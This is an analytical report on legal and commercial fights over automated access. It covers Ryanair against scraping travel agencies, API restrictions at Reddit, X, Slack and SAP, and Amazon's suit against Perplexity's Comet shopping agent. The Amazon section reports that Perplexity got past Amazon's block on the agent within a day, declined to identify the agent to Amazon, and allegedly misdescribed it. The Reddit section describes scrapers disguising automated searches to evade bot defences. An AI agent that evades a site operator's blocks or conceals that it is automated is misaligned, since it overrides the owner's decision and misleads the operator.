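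Ryanair's public case is mostly about consumers. It argues that agencies add hidden charges to its fares and to extras such as checked bags, and fail to pass on passengers' real contact and payment details. It also says that selling directly keeps its costs down. In January 2024, the Milan Court of Appeal rejected claims by the agencies Lastminute and Viaggiare that Ryanair was abusing a dominant position, and found the direct model justified partly because it eliminates the cost of intermediaries (Aviation News Online, *Ryanair says it will 'immediately appeal' €256m fine for 'abusive strategy'*).

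In Insurance Journal's *Ryanair Hit by €256 Million Fine in Italy Travel Agency Spat* (2025), the agencies' trade group, eu travel tech, accuses Ryanair of wanting to stop customers from comparing flights easily. An agency can also combine a Ryanair flight out with another airline's flight home, which Ryanair has little reason to offer. Hidden charges harm customers, but requiring agencies to show their charges would address that harm without cutting agencies off, and Ryanair's later agreements include this requirement. The dispute over extras is harder to settle because Ryanair and the agency both want to sell Ines the same suitcase allowance.

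### Blocking bots and checking faces

An agency's software booked roughly as a customer would. It searched for a flight, entered the passenger's details, logged in to a myRyanair account and paid. Booking.com sold flights through a partner, Etraveli, instead of running this software itself, which is one reason the case against it attracted attention. The law firm Proskauer pointed out that many companies hire others to scrape, so it matters whether they can be liable for that scraping.

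Ryanair built a program called Shield to find and block the bots. Shield monitored the availability, flights, seats and payment stages of booking. At payment it ran two tests. The first had to be fast because real customers were waiting, so it missed some bots. The second ran after payment, took longer and added any bot it found to the block list. A Ryanair data scientist testified that over 99 percent of the purchases Shield blocked were attempted by agencies' bots. That figure suggests that Shield rarely stopped a genuine customer, but it doesn't show how many bots got past.

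Ryanair also asked agencies' customers to verify their identity, using software from GetID that matches a face with a passport photo. About 600,000 passengers completed the online check in the year to February 2023. GetID charged $0.25 per attempt, and Ryanair put the average cost per customer at $0.59, which implies between two and three attempts per passenger on average. Ryanair's emails told passengers they would pay a €0.35 fee for the check. The check gave Ryanair better contact details, and because people who booked directly avoided it, it also gave travellers a reason to stop using agencies.

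### Contract terms in European courts

Ryanair's best-known European case involved PR Aviation, a Dutch website that compared low-cost flights and sold them for a commission. It automatically took data from a dataset linked to Ryanair's site. To use that site, visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that allowed only private, non-commercial use. The terms banned automated extraction for commercial purposes unless the company extracting the data had a written licence from Ryanair for price comparison.

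Ryanair first relied on the EU's database directive. Under the directive, copyright protects an original selection or arrangement of contents, and a separate right protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting them. The appeal court in Amsterdam found no substantial investment in the creation of the dataset, and the Dutch supreme court found no original work in it. That left Ryanair with only its contract terms, which PR Aviation argued couldn't restrict it because the directive gives lawful users certain rights that no contract can remove.

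The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that argument in *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015). The directive's rights for users apply only to databases that the directive protects, so it didn't prevent Ryanair from restricting the use of an unprotected database by contract. PR Aviation objected that this would leave the owner of an unprotected database freer to restrict users than the owner of a protected one. The court replied that the owner of a protected database has legal rights against everyone without needing a contract.

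The judgment left the validity and effect of the terms to national law, so it was a narrower victory for airlines over scrapers than is often claimed. A ticked box may not form a binding contract in every country, and a scraper can argue that its software accepted nothing. In November 2023 the Irish High Court found that Flightbox, which scraped Ryanair's site for online agencies, was bound by the terms, and permanently prohibited it from breaching them. Southwest Airlines also relied successfully on contract in the United States, where a federal court in Texas ordered the online agency Kiwi in 2021 to stop selling Southwest flights while their case continued.

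### The American verdict and its reversal

Ryanair sued Booking.com and related companies in Delaware in 2020 under the CFAA. Before the trial, the judge ruled that the CFAA did not cover pages anyone could open, which left only the payment page behind the myRyanair login at issue. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the Act with intent to defraud and awarded Ryanair $5,000. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, predicted in Travel Tomorrow that the verdict would end "internet piracy" by online agencies.

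It lasted six months. A company suing under this part of the CFAA has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, and the loss has to come from technological harm, such as the cost of stopping unauthorized access. Ryanair claimed almost $177,000. In January 2025 the judge went through its four categories and accepted less than half of one:

| Cost blamed on Booking.com | Claimed | Accepted | Reason |
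|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying customers online | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair passed the cost on to customers |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence that wrong details caused this much work |
| Running Shield | $5,362 | $2,458 | No cost records for the first half of the year |
| Fees for the booking database | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair pays the same fee for direct bookings |

The accepted figure comes from a short calculation. Shield cost $109,720 to host from late August 2022 to the end of February 2023. Ryanair attributed 80 percent of this to the payment stage, and Booking.com made 2.8 percent of the agencies' bookings:

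$109,720 × 0.80 × 0.028 = $2,458

Estimating the missing months from the later ones would have given about $4,850, which is still $150 too little.

Screen scraping leaves poor records, which weakened Ryanair's case against Booking.com. Ryanair's staff marked complaints as coming from agency customers without identifying the agency, and its technology chief had "no idea" what share concerned Booking.com. With a separate API key for each agency, Ryanair could have matched each complaint to the company that made the booking. It would still have had to show what the complaints were about, because passengers also call about late flights.

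The reversal didn't make scraping lawful. The judge held that the CFAA could apply even though both companies were European, and that adding false customer details to Ryanair's database was a technological harm. The ruling depended on a small share of low Shield costs. By the same calculation, an agency with about 5.7 percent of the agencies' bookings would have passed the $5,000 threshold with half a year of Shield costs alone.

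Ryanair appealed in February 2025, but in August the two companies announced a supply agreement and dropped the appeal, so the judge's ruling still stands. The Law Society Gazette's *Ryanair agrees deal with Booking.com owner* (2025) mentions only the earlier judgment in Ryanair's favour, which could lead readers to think that Booking.com settled because it had lost.

### Supply agreements and the Italian fine

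Ryanair signed its first direct distribution agreement in January 2024, with the British agency loveholidays. Lastminute, Kiwi, TUI, Expedia and others followed. Under these agreements, an agency receives Ryanair's flights and prices for display only. The customer chooses a flight and extras on the agency's site, then moves to Ryanair.com to confirm the purchase. The agency may set its own fees or discounts but must disclose them. Ryanair gets the passenger's real contact details, and the passenger can manage the booking directly.

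Under the agreements, agencies use structured data for the search, and customers buy on Ryanair's own page. Agencies no longer have to scrape prices, and Ryanair can still offer seat upgrades during the sale. Reuters' *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute* describes the Booking.com agreement as letting the agency resell tickets, but under the terms in Ryanair's filing, customers buy directly from Ryanair.

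Ryanair and the Italian competition authority give very different accounts of why the agencies signed. In Ryanair's version, agencies approached it after the Flightbox ruling because they wanted to respect its distribution model. The Italian Competition Authority's *Ryanair DAC and its parent company Ryanair Holdings plc fined* (2025) describes a strategy that began with plans in late 2022 and became harsher over time:

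- From April 2023, Ryanair demanded facial recognition from customers who had booked through agencies.
- At the end of 2023, it blocked agencies' bookings entirely or on and off, for example by refusing their payment methods and deleting accounts linked to them in bulk.
- In early 2024, it imposed the agreements, with terms that restricted agencies from combining Ryanair flights with other services. It kept up the pressure with more blocking and a campaign against "pirate" agencies.

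The authority fined Ryanair €255.8 million for abusing a dominant position. The Flightbox ruling, the blocking and the first agreement all happened within about three months, so it is unclear from the timing alone whether the ruling or the blocking persuaded the agencies to sign. Both probably did, since an agency that had just lost its scraping supplier would have been more willing to sign if its own bookings were failing too.

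The two Italian decisions conflict less than Ryanair suggests, because they cover different periods. Bird & Bird's *The Italian Competition Authority has sanctioned Ryanair for abuse of dominant position* explains that the Milan court's ruling concerned 2005 to 2021, while the authority's decision covers April 2023 to April 2025. By 2022–24 Ryanair carried 38 to 39 percent of passengers on domestic and European routes to and from Italy, over 20 percentage points more than its nearest rival. A company may be free to sell directly while it is one of many competitors, yet break the law if it obstructs agencies once they can't do without it.

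The authority considered the abuse to have ended in April 2025 because Ryanair then offered agencies a fuller version of its booking frame, which they could build into their own sites under their own branding and connect through APIs. It considered that these APIs could restore competition if Ryanair implemented them properly. Ryanair calls the decision baseless and has appealed. It expects the appeal to take up to three years and has set aside €85 million, a third of the fine.

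eDreams, a large agency, has refused Ryanair's terms and is still fighting its scraping claim. *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court* (Corry, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Irish High Court rejected eDreams' argument that Irish courts had no jurisdiction over the claim. The court hasn't yet decided whether eDreams did anything unlawful. eDreams had earlier promised the court never to use Travel Agent Direct, the channel that Ryanair reserves for traditional agents. Ryanair had accused it of buying flights there and reselling them at higher prices. A structured route can therefore also be used for sales that its owner didn't intend, although the owner can at least close the account.

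### What goes wrong for travellers

Ryanair's computer expert made ten test bookings through Booking.com in the summer of 2023. Each time, Ryanair received a different email address and payment card from the ones he had entered. When he booked directly with Ryanair, both matched. The confirmations for all ten Booking.com bookings still reached him, so somebody was forwarding Ryanair's emails. The test was small and Ryanair had commissioned it, but it showed that the airline couldn't contact the passenger without the agency's help.

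Forwarding may be good enough for a confirmation but not for a cancellation on the morning of the flight. Ryanair's technology chief testified, without giving figures, that agency customers complained more than others, often because nobody had told them about a change. Its marketing chief described refunds that Ryanair had sent to agencies' cards and that never reached the customer. Ryanair then made suspected agency customers verify their payment details before it would refund them, which protected their money but added a step. Booking.com's owner, Booking Holdings (2025), announced that its agreement with Ryanair removes this verification because the airline now gets the right details with the booking.

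These problems also occur without scraping. When a traditional travel agent books through a GDS, the airline usually sends notice of a new departure time to the agent's message queue and returns any refund through the agency that issued the ticket. If the agent is slow to read the queue, the traveller can arrive at the airport three hours early. However, the GDS has a defined place for contact details and records which agency made the booking, so the airline knows whom to ask.

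Every route can also show a stale price. Suppose an agency's site shows Ines a £30 fare that its software found ten minutes ago, and the airline has since raised it to £42. A GDS lets the agency check the price again before it sells the ticket, and an NDC offer has a time limit, so the agency knows when to ask again. An agency that scrapes may not discover the difference until the payment page. It then has to pay the extra £12 or tell Ines that the fare has gone up, and she may reasonably think that it tricked her.

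### AI agents as travel agents

AI agents can reach flights through the same companies. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in October 2025. Booking.com and Expedia were among the first, so users can search their offers inside a conversation. Sabre announced an MCP server for its search and booking functions the same year. With either connection, someone still needs a contract with the distribution system or the airline, and the right to issue the ticket.

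The connection alone may not be enough to book a Ryanair flight. Ryanair lets the GDSs supply traditional agents and closed corporate platforms, but an AI assistant that sells flights to the public looks much more like an online agency. It would probably need its own agreement with Ryanair or have to work through an agency that has one. Under the standard agreement, Ines or her agent would then have to finish the booking through the on-screen interface at Ryanair.com.

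A computer-use agent could also do the whole job on Ryanair's site, in a browser where Ines is logged in. This would solve some of the problems agencies' bots caused, because Ryanair would get her real email address and her own card, and any refund would go to her. But Shield was built to detect automation. Almost all the purchases it blocked in 2022–23 came from agencies, and as more people send their own agents to book, a growing share of blocked purchases will come from customers Ryanair would want.

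Ryanair's old terms don't settle whether such an agent is welcome. They let people make bookings for private purposes and prohibited automated extraction for commercial ones. Ines is booking for private purposes, but with an agent sold to her by a commercial company. Ryanair might accept the agent because it wants accurate bookings, or object because an agent told to find the cheapest seat will always decline extras such as luggage, priority boarding and car hire.

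## Reddit, X and Slack: APIs that were priced or restricted

Unlike Ryanair, which kept online agencies out from the start, X, Reddit and Slack let outside developers use their APIs for years, largely for free, and changed the terms after people had built businesses and research projects on them. The developers' contracts gave them little protection. The API terms of Slack, a workplace messaging company, allowed it to end a developer's access "with or without cause, and without notice" (Slack, 2022).

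| | Change took effect | Earlier access | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (then Twitter) | Spring 2023 | Up to 2 million tweets a month, free | 10,000 tweets a month for $100 |
| Reddit | July 1, 2023 | Free | Free up to 100 requests a minute per app, then $0.24 per 1,000 requests |
| Slack | May 29, 2025 | At least 50 requests a minute, up to 1,000 messages each | One request a minute, up to 15 messages, for new commercial apps outside Slack's app store |

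### Twitter prices its data

Twitter gave developers very little notice. According to a letter from members of Congress to its owner, Elon Musk (Rep. Trahan's office, 2023), the company first said that free access would end by February 9, 2023, changed the plan on February 8, and then postponed it without setting a new date. Under the final notice, reproduced in *New Twitter API Tiers* (Tsai, 2023), programs that only post could still use a free tier, limited to 1,500 tweets a month, but reading tweets required payment.

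Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said the change was needed to stop automated spam. Tsai objected that the tiers don't fit that goal, because spammers could still post for free while researchers who only wanted to read had to pay.

Twitter's new API prices hurt academics most. *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) reported that researchers had published more than 17,500 papers based on Twitter data since 2020. The old free allowance was 2 million tweets a month, according to BNN Bloomberg. Collecting that many on the $100 plan would take 200 months. The enterprise plans cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month, and researchers writing for Nieman Lab argued that even these were too small for studying the whole platform. Twitter had previously sold researchers a cheap 10 percent sample, about a billion tweets a month.

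### Reddit and the $20 million estimate

Christian Selig was the only developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit on an iPhone. His estimate, quoted in Engadget's *Reddit app developer says the site’s new API rules will cost him*, used Apollo's 7 billion requests in the previous month:

7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, disputed the estimate. In his post announcing the prices, as LvxferreM reposted it, he put the cost for a typical third-party app at less than $1 per user per month. A dollar buys about 4,170 requests, or 140 a day for a month. The estimate is compatible with Huffman's figure if Apollo had more than 1.7 million users. If it had fewer, its users were making more requests on average than Reddit considered typical.

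Reddit gave several reasons. In April 2023 Huffman wanted to stop companies such as Google and OpenAI from training AI models on Reddit's data without paying. By June, Fortune noted, the company was talking more about becoming a "self-sustaining business". A spokesman told BNN Bloomberg that Reddit spent millions on hosting and had set prices comparable to its own costs. Selig, in his transcript of a call with the company, described the $20 million as Apollo's "opportunity cost" to Reddit, which, unlike hosting costs, includes what Reddit could have earned if Apollo's users had used Reddit's own app.

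Nearly 9,000 of Reddit's forums closed temporarily in protest, according to Fortune. Volunteer moderators said they depended on outside apps to remove spam and make the site accessible. Reddit exempted moderation tools and some non-commercial accessibility apps, and said 98 percent of apps would remain free, Fortune reported. That figure counts apps rather than users, so the few apps that had to pay could have included the most popular ones.

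### Slack limits reading

Slack slowed down the two API methods that fetch conversations rather than charging for messages. The limit applied to new commercial apps that Slack hadn't approved for its app store, the Slack Marketplace. At the old rate, an app could copy a channel of 100,000 messages in about two minutes. At the new rate of 15 messages a minute, copying the same channel takes more than four and a half days.

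Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) explains that unvetted apps could use these methods to copy large amounts of sensitive conversation, and that bulk copies can undermine controls such as private channel membership. If someone leaves a private channel, Slack can stop showing them its messages, but it can't control an outside company's search index that already contains them. As an alternative, Slack offered a search API that lets apps query messages when they need them, without storing them.

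Even for apps approved for the Slack Marketplace, new contract terms forbid bulk export, lasting copies and the use of Slack data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Deccan Herald's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data*, a Reuters story, says the restrictions apply even if a customer permits the outside company to search and store its messages. The story also suggests that Slack's owner, the business software company Salesforce, wanted the data for its own AI products. Glean, which sells AI search across a company's applications, told its customers that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data", CX Today reported.

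Slack's rule both protects privacy and limits competition, so the two purposes are hard to separate. If privacy had been the only purpose, Slack could have let customers approve a vendor that met strict security standards and deleted messages when Slack did.

Dust, which builds AI assistants for companies, responded by seeking a Marketplace listing. Plain, a customer support company, stopped using the affected methods, so its software no longer imports replies to conversations that began before its bot joined the channel. Zulip (2025), a competing chat service, claimed that the limits also prevented customers from building internal tools to process their own messages. Slack's current notice contradicts this, since apps that a customer builds for itself keep the old limits. Slack first planned to limit existing installations of commercial apps from September 2, 2025, then from March 3, 2026,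 and now exempts them.

### Business software in 2026

SAP makes software that large companies use to manage accounts, purchasing and stock. A policy it published on April 27, 2026 prohibits using SAP's APIs with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes the company has endorsed (SAP, 2026). The policy also prohibits large-scale data extraction outside those routes, and SAP may slow or cut off access for customers who don't comply.

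SAP's main reason for the restrictions is traffic. According to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) from ASUG, an association of SAP customers, SAP software architect Christof Momm said that agents with too little context work by trial and error, which multiplies their calls. He also said SAP had already had to slow some customers to protect others. The German-speaking user group DSAG accepted that some security concerns were legitimate, but its *New SAP API Policy* (2026) said the restrictions seemed to go beyond what was technically necessary.

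SAP has been more lenient in practice than the policy's wording. In slides for customers, SAP (2026) promised no automatic blocks and said they could use any AI platform that connects through MCP or through A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents. So far it has prohibited only one interface, an internal one that customers used to copy data in bulk. SAP also sells its own agents, called Joule, and prefers that outside agents hand tasks to them. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned of a "2027 pricing cliff" that SAP wasn't discussing, although SAP's chief executive had told investors that customers wouldn't pay to access their own data.

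SAP's policy covers APIs, extensions and related data connections but doesn't mention the screens employees use, so it doesn't seem to cover an agent that clicks through those screens in an employee's account. SAP could still object under the customer's main contract, or argue that the agent is evading the API limits by "impersonation techniques", which the policy forbids. The policy is meant to protect servers from agents, but it could lead some agents to use the screens instead, where SAP would find them harder to recognize.

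In May 2026 ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT requests and other office work, introduced Action Fabric, a layer that outside agents have to pass through. ServiceNow bills customers for the actions agents complete there. A JPMorgan analyst called this effectively a tax on using outside agents with data the customer already stores in ServiceNow, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026). The monitoring company Datadog instead limited its MCP server to 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month, with exceptions.

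### Advertising and per-user fees

These companies had reason to offer free APIs while outside programs brought in more users, but they have less reason to when a program replaces a person whose use of the product earned them money.

Reddit earns most of its money from advertising. When someone read Reddit through Apollo, Reddit's servers supplied the content, but Reddit couldn't show that person ads in its own app. Moving readers back to that app would let Reddit sell more advertising, as TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained* points out. The API's price therefore didn't need to match the cost of answering a request. The data was also worth far more to some buyers than to others. Reddit's 2024 share prospectus disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years.

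Business software companies mostly charge per user. Suppose a company licenses software for 100 clerks at $50 each per month. If an agent takes over the work of 60 clerks and the company cancels their licences, the software maker loses $3,000 a month, although its software is doing just as much work. If the agent makes 300,000 API calls a month, charging one cent per call would recover the $3,000.

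The software maker can charge this way because API calls identify the program making them, which is also how Reddit could tell Selig what Apollo would owe. If the agent works through the screen in one remaining clerk's account, the software maker still loses the 60 licences, but its log shows only one clerk doing an unusual amount of work. The software maker can limit how fast an account works or forbid automation in the contract, but it can't easily bill for the agent. Advertising has a similar problem, because an agent that opens a page may also load its ads, and the site might then charge an advertiser for a view that no person had.

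The owners' other reasons may also be valid. Seven billion requests a month cost money to answer, and agents that call an API by trial and error can slow it down for everyone. But where the terms go further than running servers or protecting privacy requires, as with JPMorgan's higher fees for payment companies, the owner is probably protecting revenue too.

### What developers did next

Developers' best-documented response to the API changes was to shut down their products. Apollo, Reddit is Fun and Sync decided to close before Reddit's charges began, according to Huffman's post, quoted by Marketing-Interactive. Social Media Today reported that several makers of Twitter tools also announced that they would shut down.

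Larger companies have more often paid for access. Google and OpenAI both signed data agreements with Reddit in 2024. In 2025 Salesforce pressed software firms to sell through its app store, which takes a 15 percent commission, if their products use its customers' data, according to Shopifreaks' *Salesforce raises fees for apps that tap its data* (2025). Some firms accepted the higher costs. Fivetran, which copies data between business systems, said the change was more about revenue than security. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben that its policies hadn't changed recently, but acknowledged that it had adjusted the price of connections.

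Evidence that API users switched to scraping is much weaker. At the end of June 2023, three months after Twitter published its new prices, it stopped showing tweets to people who weren't logged in. Musk blamed companies for aggressively scraping the site, but he didn't show that they were former API customers. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed Reddit's claims, which in any case concern an AI company collecting text in bulk rather than an app developer who could no longer afford the API.

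### Scraping public pages in US law

A company that declines to pay for an API may still be able to collect the data its owner displays publicly. The leading American case began in 2017, when LinkedIn told hiQ Labs to stop scraping its members' public profiles. hiQ used the profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn argued that further scraping would be access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

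The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022. It reasoned that the CFAA is a law against breaking in, and that a visitor probably can't lack authorization to open a page that anybody can visit without a password. The ruling was preliminary, and hiQ still lost the larger dispute. Scraping that doesn't violate the CFAA can still break a contract, and in November 2022 the trial court found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited hiQ's scraping and the fake accounts its contractors had used. The case ended a month later, when hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

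The main issue in *Meta v. Bright Data* was whether Meta's terms of service applied to the scraping. Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and so had accepted those terms. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the terms covered people using the services through an account and didn't prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything behind a login, and it dropped the case the following month.

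X also sued Bright Data, and in May 2024 another judge in the same district dismissed its complaint. He went further than the first judge, reasoning that X would create a private copyright system in conflict with the federal one if it could use contract and similar state-law claims to stop people copying posts. X's users own the copyright in those posts, and X has only a licence to display them. The judge left open a claim that scraping had damaged X's servers, but X had not described enough harm to support it.

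Reddit made a different argument in October 2025, when it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York. According to the complaint, the data companies copied Reddit's text from Google's search results rather than from Reddit itself, disguising automated searches to get past Google's defences against bots. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity reproduced it within hours.

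Reddit relied on a part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works. This avoids the contract problem, because the rule applies whether or not the scraper accepted any terms. The rule is an awkward fit in other ways, because Reddit's users own most of the posts, the defences belong to Google, and anyone can read the search results in an ordinary browser. Reddit's best answer is that a measure that blocks programs still controls access, even if it lets people through. Google made a similar claim against SerpApi that December. If courts accept the argument, a site could gain legal protection for public pages by adding a bot detector, and much of what hiQ won would matter less.

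A login changes the analysis because it adds the password requirement that was missing in hiQ's case, and because opening an account usually means accepting terms. The Delaware judge in Ryanair's case also distinguished public pages from those behind a login. An agent can read a public Reddit thread for Ines without logging in. Slack messages and SAP invoices require a login, so an agent that reads them on the screen has to rely on the permission of the employee whose account it uses.

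## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is using the website?

The user's permission may not be enough if the site's owner objects. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. So far the case has depended on whether the website is being used by the customer who asks for batteries or by the company whose software chooses what to click. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided the user was probably the customer. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had considered how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents.

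### How Comet shops

Suppose Ines has signed in to Amazon in Comet and asks the assistant to buy AA batteries. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes a loop much like that of other screen agents:

1. Comet, running on Ines's laptop, loads a page from Amazon, and the assistant takes a screenshot.
2. The assistant sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
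3. The servers send back an instruction, such as a click on the search box.
4. Comet carries out the click on the laptop, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

```
Amazon's servers
    ^  |
    |  |   page requests go up, pages come down
    |  v
Comet on Ines's laptop
    |  ^
    |  |   screenshots go down, instructions come up
    v  |
Perplexity's servers
```

Amazon receives requests from Ines's own internet connection, with her session cookie attached. Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Perplexity receives pictures of the pages, which may show Ines's address and past orders. On the facts the appeals court accepted, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

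### From the first warning to the amended complaint

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to operate in the Amazon store. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, a Perplexity executive falsely replied that Comet was not "agentic". On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand on October 31, and sued four days later under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

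On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Chesney paused the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for a longer pause, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court granted one before the seven days ran out, so the ban never took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

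At the June hearing, one of the three appeal judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban, Law360 reported. On August 4, the panel vacated the injunction. Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's factual findings and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied Amazon's request on September 10.

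The lawsuit continues in the lower court. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon as now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation yet. If Amazon shows that Perplexity's servers did communicate with its own, it will disprove the factual basis for the August ruling.

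### What it means to access a computer

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which Ryanair failed to do in Delaware. Chesney had concentrated on authorization. The appeal judges started with "accessed" and did not need to reach the other elements.

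The Ninth Circuit panel took "access" to mean "entering a computer system itself", following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren was a police officer who was allowed to search a licence-plate database and did so for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because liability under the Act depends on whether someone may enter a system or part of it, not on their purpose.

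The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer in this way, and the panel read "whoever" as meaning a person. It described the assistant as a tool, however advanced. That alone would not clear Perplexity, because companies count as persons under the definition the panel used, and a company can use a tool to break into a computer. The panel also had to decide who was using the tool, and it found that Ines was, since she gave the order and her browser sent every request to Amazon.

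This reasoning is harder to accept under the California law, which also covers a person who causes access. Ines asks for batteries and then watches while Perplexity's servers choose which product to open and when to press the button. In ordinary language, the servers cause her browser to open those pages. The panel replied that even the broader law focuses on the person who accesses or causes access, and that this person was still the user. It gave more weight to her decision to start the task than to the software's later choices.

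### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Amazon's best precedent was the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that brought together a person's social network accounts. Users willingly gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and Power caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter demanding that Power stop and tried to block it, but Power continued. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access even though users had shared their credentials, and that Power violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter.

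The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's key and permission to open the friend's safe deposit box, but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can still turn him away. Amazon could reasonably make the same argument about Comet. Amazon had not consented to Comet's access, even though Ines had. It had told Perplexity to stop, and Perplexity had got past a barrier.

Perplexity could cite *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a federal trial court held that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. But Comet's assistant also opens pages and places orders.

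| | Power Ventures | BrandTotal's extension | Comet's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | Collected data already on the user's computer | Opened pages and bought products |
| Where requests to the site came from | The company's own systems | The user's browser | The user's browser |
| Did the company access the site? | Yes, the court assumed | No | Probably not |

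The panel decided that neither case was a close match and treated the source of the requests as the decisive difference. It added that the 2016 court had mainly discussed authorization and assumed without much analysis that Power was the one accessing Facebook. The panel therefore did not have to follow the earlier ruling or reject it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the result but notes that some had hoped the court would revoke *Power Ventures*. That case still applies to a company whose own servers log in with users' passwords after the site has told it to stop.

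Oddly, the August reasoning might have protected Power if it had given its users a program that sent the messages from their own computers, even though Facebook would have received the same unwanted messages either way.

### The rule of lenity and the limits of the ruling

The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, and its words must mean the same thing in either kind of case. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The panel feared that Amazon's reading could expose users to prosecution merely for shopping with an AI-assisted browser, even though Congress wrote the Act to stop hacking.

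The judges also compared the harm each side would suffer. They found Amazon's evidence weak because it rested partly on the possibility that the assistant might not pick the best product or price, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

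"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote. It decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on early evidence, so a trial could end differently. The ruling covers only "access" under the two anti-hacking laws and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. The panel also said that more direct communication with a website's servers, or more control by the developer, could change the answer.

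A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The Ninth Circuit considered two statutes and one design, and its rulings do not bind federal courts in the rest of the country.

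Amazon could bring several other claims. Breach of contract is the simplest claim against a customer, who has accepted Amazon's terms, but to use it against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company had accepted them too. Amazon could instead argue that Perplexity knowingly led customers to break their contracts. Ropes & Gray also lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property that courts have applied to servers. X's similar claim against Bright Data failed because X had not described enough harm, and a browser that loads pages at the pace of one shopper would probably do even less harm to Amazon's servers.

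### Amazon's case for knowing who is there

Amazon has a good argument that it should know when a program is acting in a customer's account. If Ines says she never ordered the 400 batteries she received, it matters whether she placed the order herself, her agent misread the page, or a thief had her password, but Amazon's log shows the same session in all three cases. Identification would also let Amazon slow down or block one faulty version of an agent without affecting anyone else.

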